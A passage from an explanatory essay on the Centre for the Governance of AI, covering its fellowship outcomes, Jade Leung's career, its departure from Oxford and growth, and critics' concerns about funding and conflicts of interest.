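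GovAI's description of its government connections should be read with the same care. In a June 2026 notice for a course on American AI policy, GovAI listed the National Security Council, the Senate and the Department of Commerce among the places where its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" had worked. That group includes people whose careers began long before they became involved with the centre. Richard Danzig, for instance, had been Secretary of the Navy two decades before GovAI listed him as an affiliate.

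GovAI took 81 fellows in 2025 (Garfinkel's introduction to the same report gives 74) and received about 18,000 applications, nearly twice as many as the year before. About 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others were studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including AI safety.

An outside count supports roughly the same conclusion. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay gathered the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowship programmes, 118 of them from GovAI, and estimated that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay made the estimate quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field may be less likely to do.

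Neither figure measures how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway, which Clay lists as an open question. GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200 in 2025, so other employers would probably have wanted the people it chose too. About a fifth of the GovAI alumni in Clay's data had also done another fellowship, so another programme may share the credit for their careers. GovAI receives 18,000 applications a year, so it could probably run a fair test by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

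### Leung at OpenAI and in government

Leung also went to OpenAI, where she became Governance Lead. The move fitted her 2018 case for company leadership.

By 2023 her published work put more weight on the role of the state. She co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which helped to popularise "frontier AI" as a name for the most capable models and argued that society needs to manage their risks in advance. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which she also co-wrote that year, argues that the usual ways of building general-purpose AI tend to produce harmful abilities along with useful ones, and proposes testing models for dangerous abilities. Anderljung was the first author of the first paper and Shevlane of the second, so Leung was still working with people from the centre three years after she left. Both papers had many authors, so not everything in them should be credited to Leung.

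The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, around the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute tests advanced models and researches their risks, which is close to what the paper on evaluation recommended. Leung, who in 2018 had urged great caution about talking to security agencies at all, became its Chief Technology Officer and later also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month, become Vice-Chair of the institute and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

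According to the announcement, Leung played a leading role in establishing the institute and helped to build its technical research. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also credited her with an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and with setting up "AI Growth Zones" across the country. Ministers are generous when thanking someone who is leaving, and many officials must have worked on all of these. But the posts she held are on record, and few people from the early field have held posts closer to a head of government.

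Leung's career is the strongest example for Dafoe's view that research does most of its good through people rather than papers. At GovAI she held her first management post in the field and worked with colleagues she kept writing with. But her roughly three years at OpenAI also shaped what she knew, and she already had experience and ambition when she joined the centre.

### Leaving Oxford

GovAI became independent because its director, Dafoe, changed jobs. In 2021 he had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, but Oxford would not let him hold both positions. The centre's status at the university depended on his appointment, so the group decided to become a non-profit. It also expected less administration and more freedom to try new activities, and most of its members already worked outside Oxford. Garfinkel became acting director, and Dafoe became president, an advisory role.

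The timing was lucky, because a research centre that depended on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for its staff and premises could hardly have grown under the restrictions FHI faced. According to FHI, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. In a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the decision difficult and praised the institute's "important contribution", but did not explain the closure.

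GovAI became independent in stages. At first it used the legal and financial structure of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs much of that movement's shared work. GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. It moved its UK office from Oxford to London that April, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30. Its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million. It also ran its first fellowship in Washington and planned an office there.

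Some of this growth came from the field as a whole. Dafoe and Anderljung wrote about the rapid growth of AI governance in a review of 2019 with 50 contributors from 44 institutions. Cambridge and Berkeley already had centres working on AI policy, and CSET was hiring in Washington. More recently, the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where O'Keefe directs research, shows that the institute's staff grew from 20 to 28 in a year, and its fellowship applications from 638 to 6,089. Interest in AI policy was clearly rising elsewhere too, so GovAI can't treat its own application numbers as a measure of its influence.

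But the other centres aren't a clean comparison either. O'Keefe learned the field partly at GovAI, and Toner and Zwetsloot were both GovAI affiliates while working at CSET. Without GovAI, some of these organisations would have had to find different people, or the same people with less experience.

### The critics' case

American politicians have mostly criticised organisations close to GovAI, but much of their argument applies to GovAI as well. In 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wrote to federal agencies about a scheme that lets outside organisations lend them staff. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Cruz feared AI specialists on loan were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders rather than the public. He named Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy distributes, and claimed that large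 AI companies were using the scheme against their competitors.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in think tanks and government. Some of the fellows had worked on policies that matter to effective altruists. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute*, a secondary source, lists Zwetsloot as a co-founder and Open Philanthropy as the first funder.

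The first article also contains the reply that two Biden officials' ties to CSET don't show that CSET or its donors dictated their opinions. Cruz's claim about AI companies needs more evidence than who paid someone's salary.

A less conspiratorial version of the argument, and one that is harder to answer, is that a donor who pays for most of a small field decides which questions get studied by choosing people and projects, without having to give anyone orders. GovAI was very exposed to this. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, about four-fifths of the listed total, and less than $800,000 from two other funds combined. In 2025 the donors were Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and members of the public. Several of these have close ties to effective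 altruism, so having more donors hasn't brought in many different outlooks.

GovAI's researchers did more than repeat what effective altruists already believed. The centre made Garfinkel, a public critic of the standard arguments for AI risk, its director.

The movement of staff into AI companies also raises a worry about conflicts of interest. GovAI first planned for Dafoe to help lead the independent centre while working at DeepMind, and a critic asked how it could then study the regulation of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, without a severe conflict. GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decision and that it did not accept money from private companies. Making Dafoe an adviser instead of a co-leader also reduced the conflict.

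Even so, four of GovAI's listed affiliates now work at Google DeepMind, and GovAI staff comment on AI companies' safety policies while publishing research on them. Their best defence is that the companies make many of the important decisions, and researchers who never talk to them will understand those decisions poorly. That is a good reason for contact, but it also makes it important to have other researchers who don't depend on the companies' goodwill.

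The oldest complaint is that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from people AI already harms. One of Leung's listeners made it in 2018, and two of the centre's associates, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, later wrote a paper on whether near-term and long-term concerns conflict. In 2020 GovAI helped organise a NeurIPS workshop whose speakers included Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and Cathy O'Neil, all known for their work on the harms of existing systems. GovAI's recent research on jobs also partly concerns the present. But discrimination was not among the six main research areas it described for 2025.
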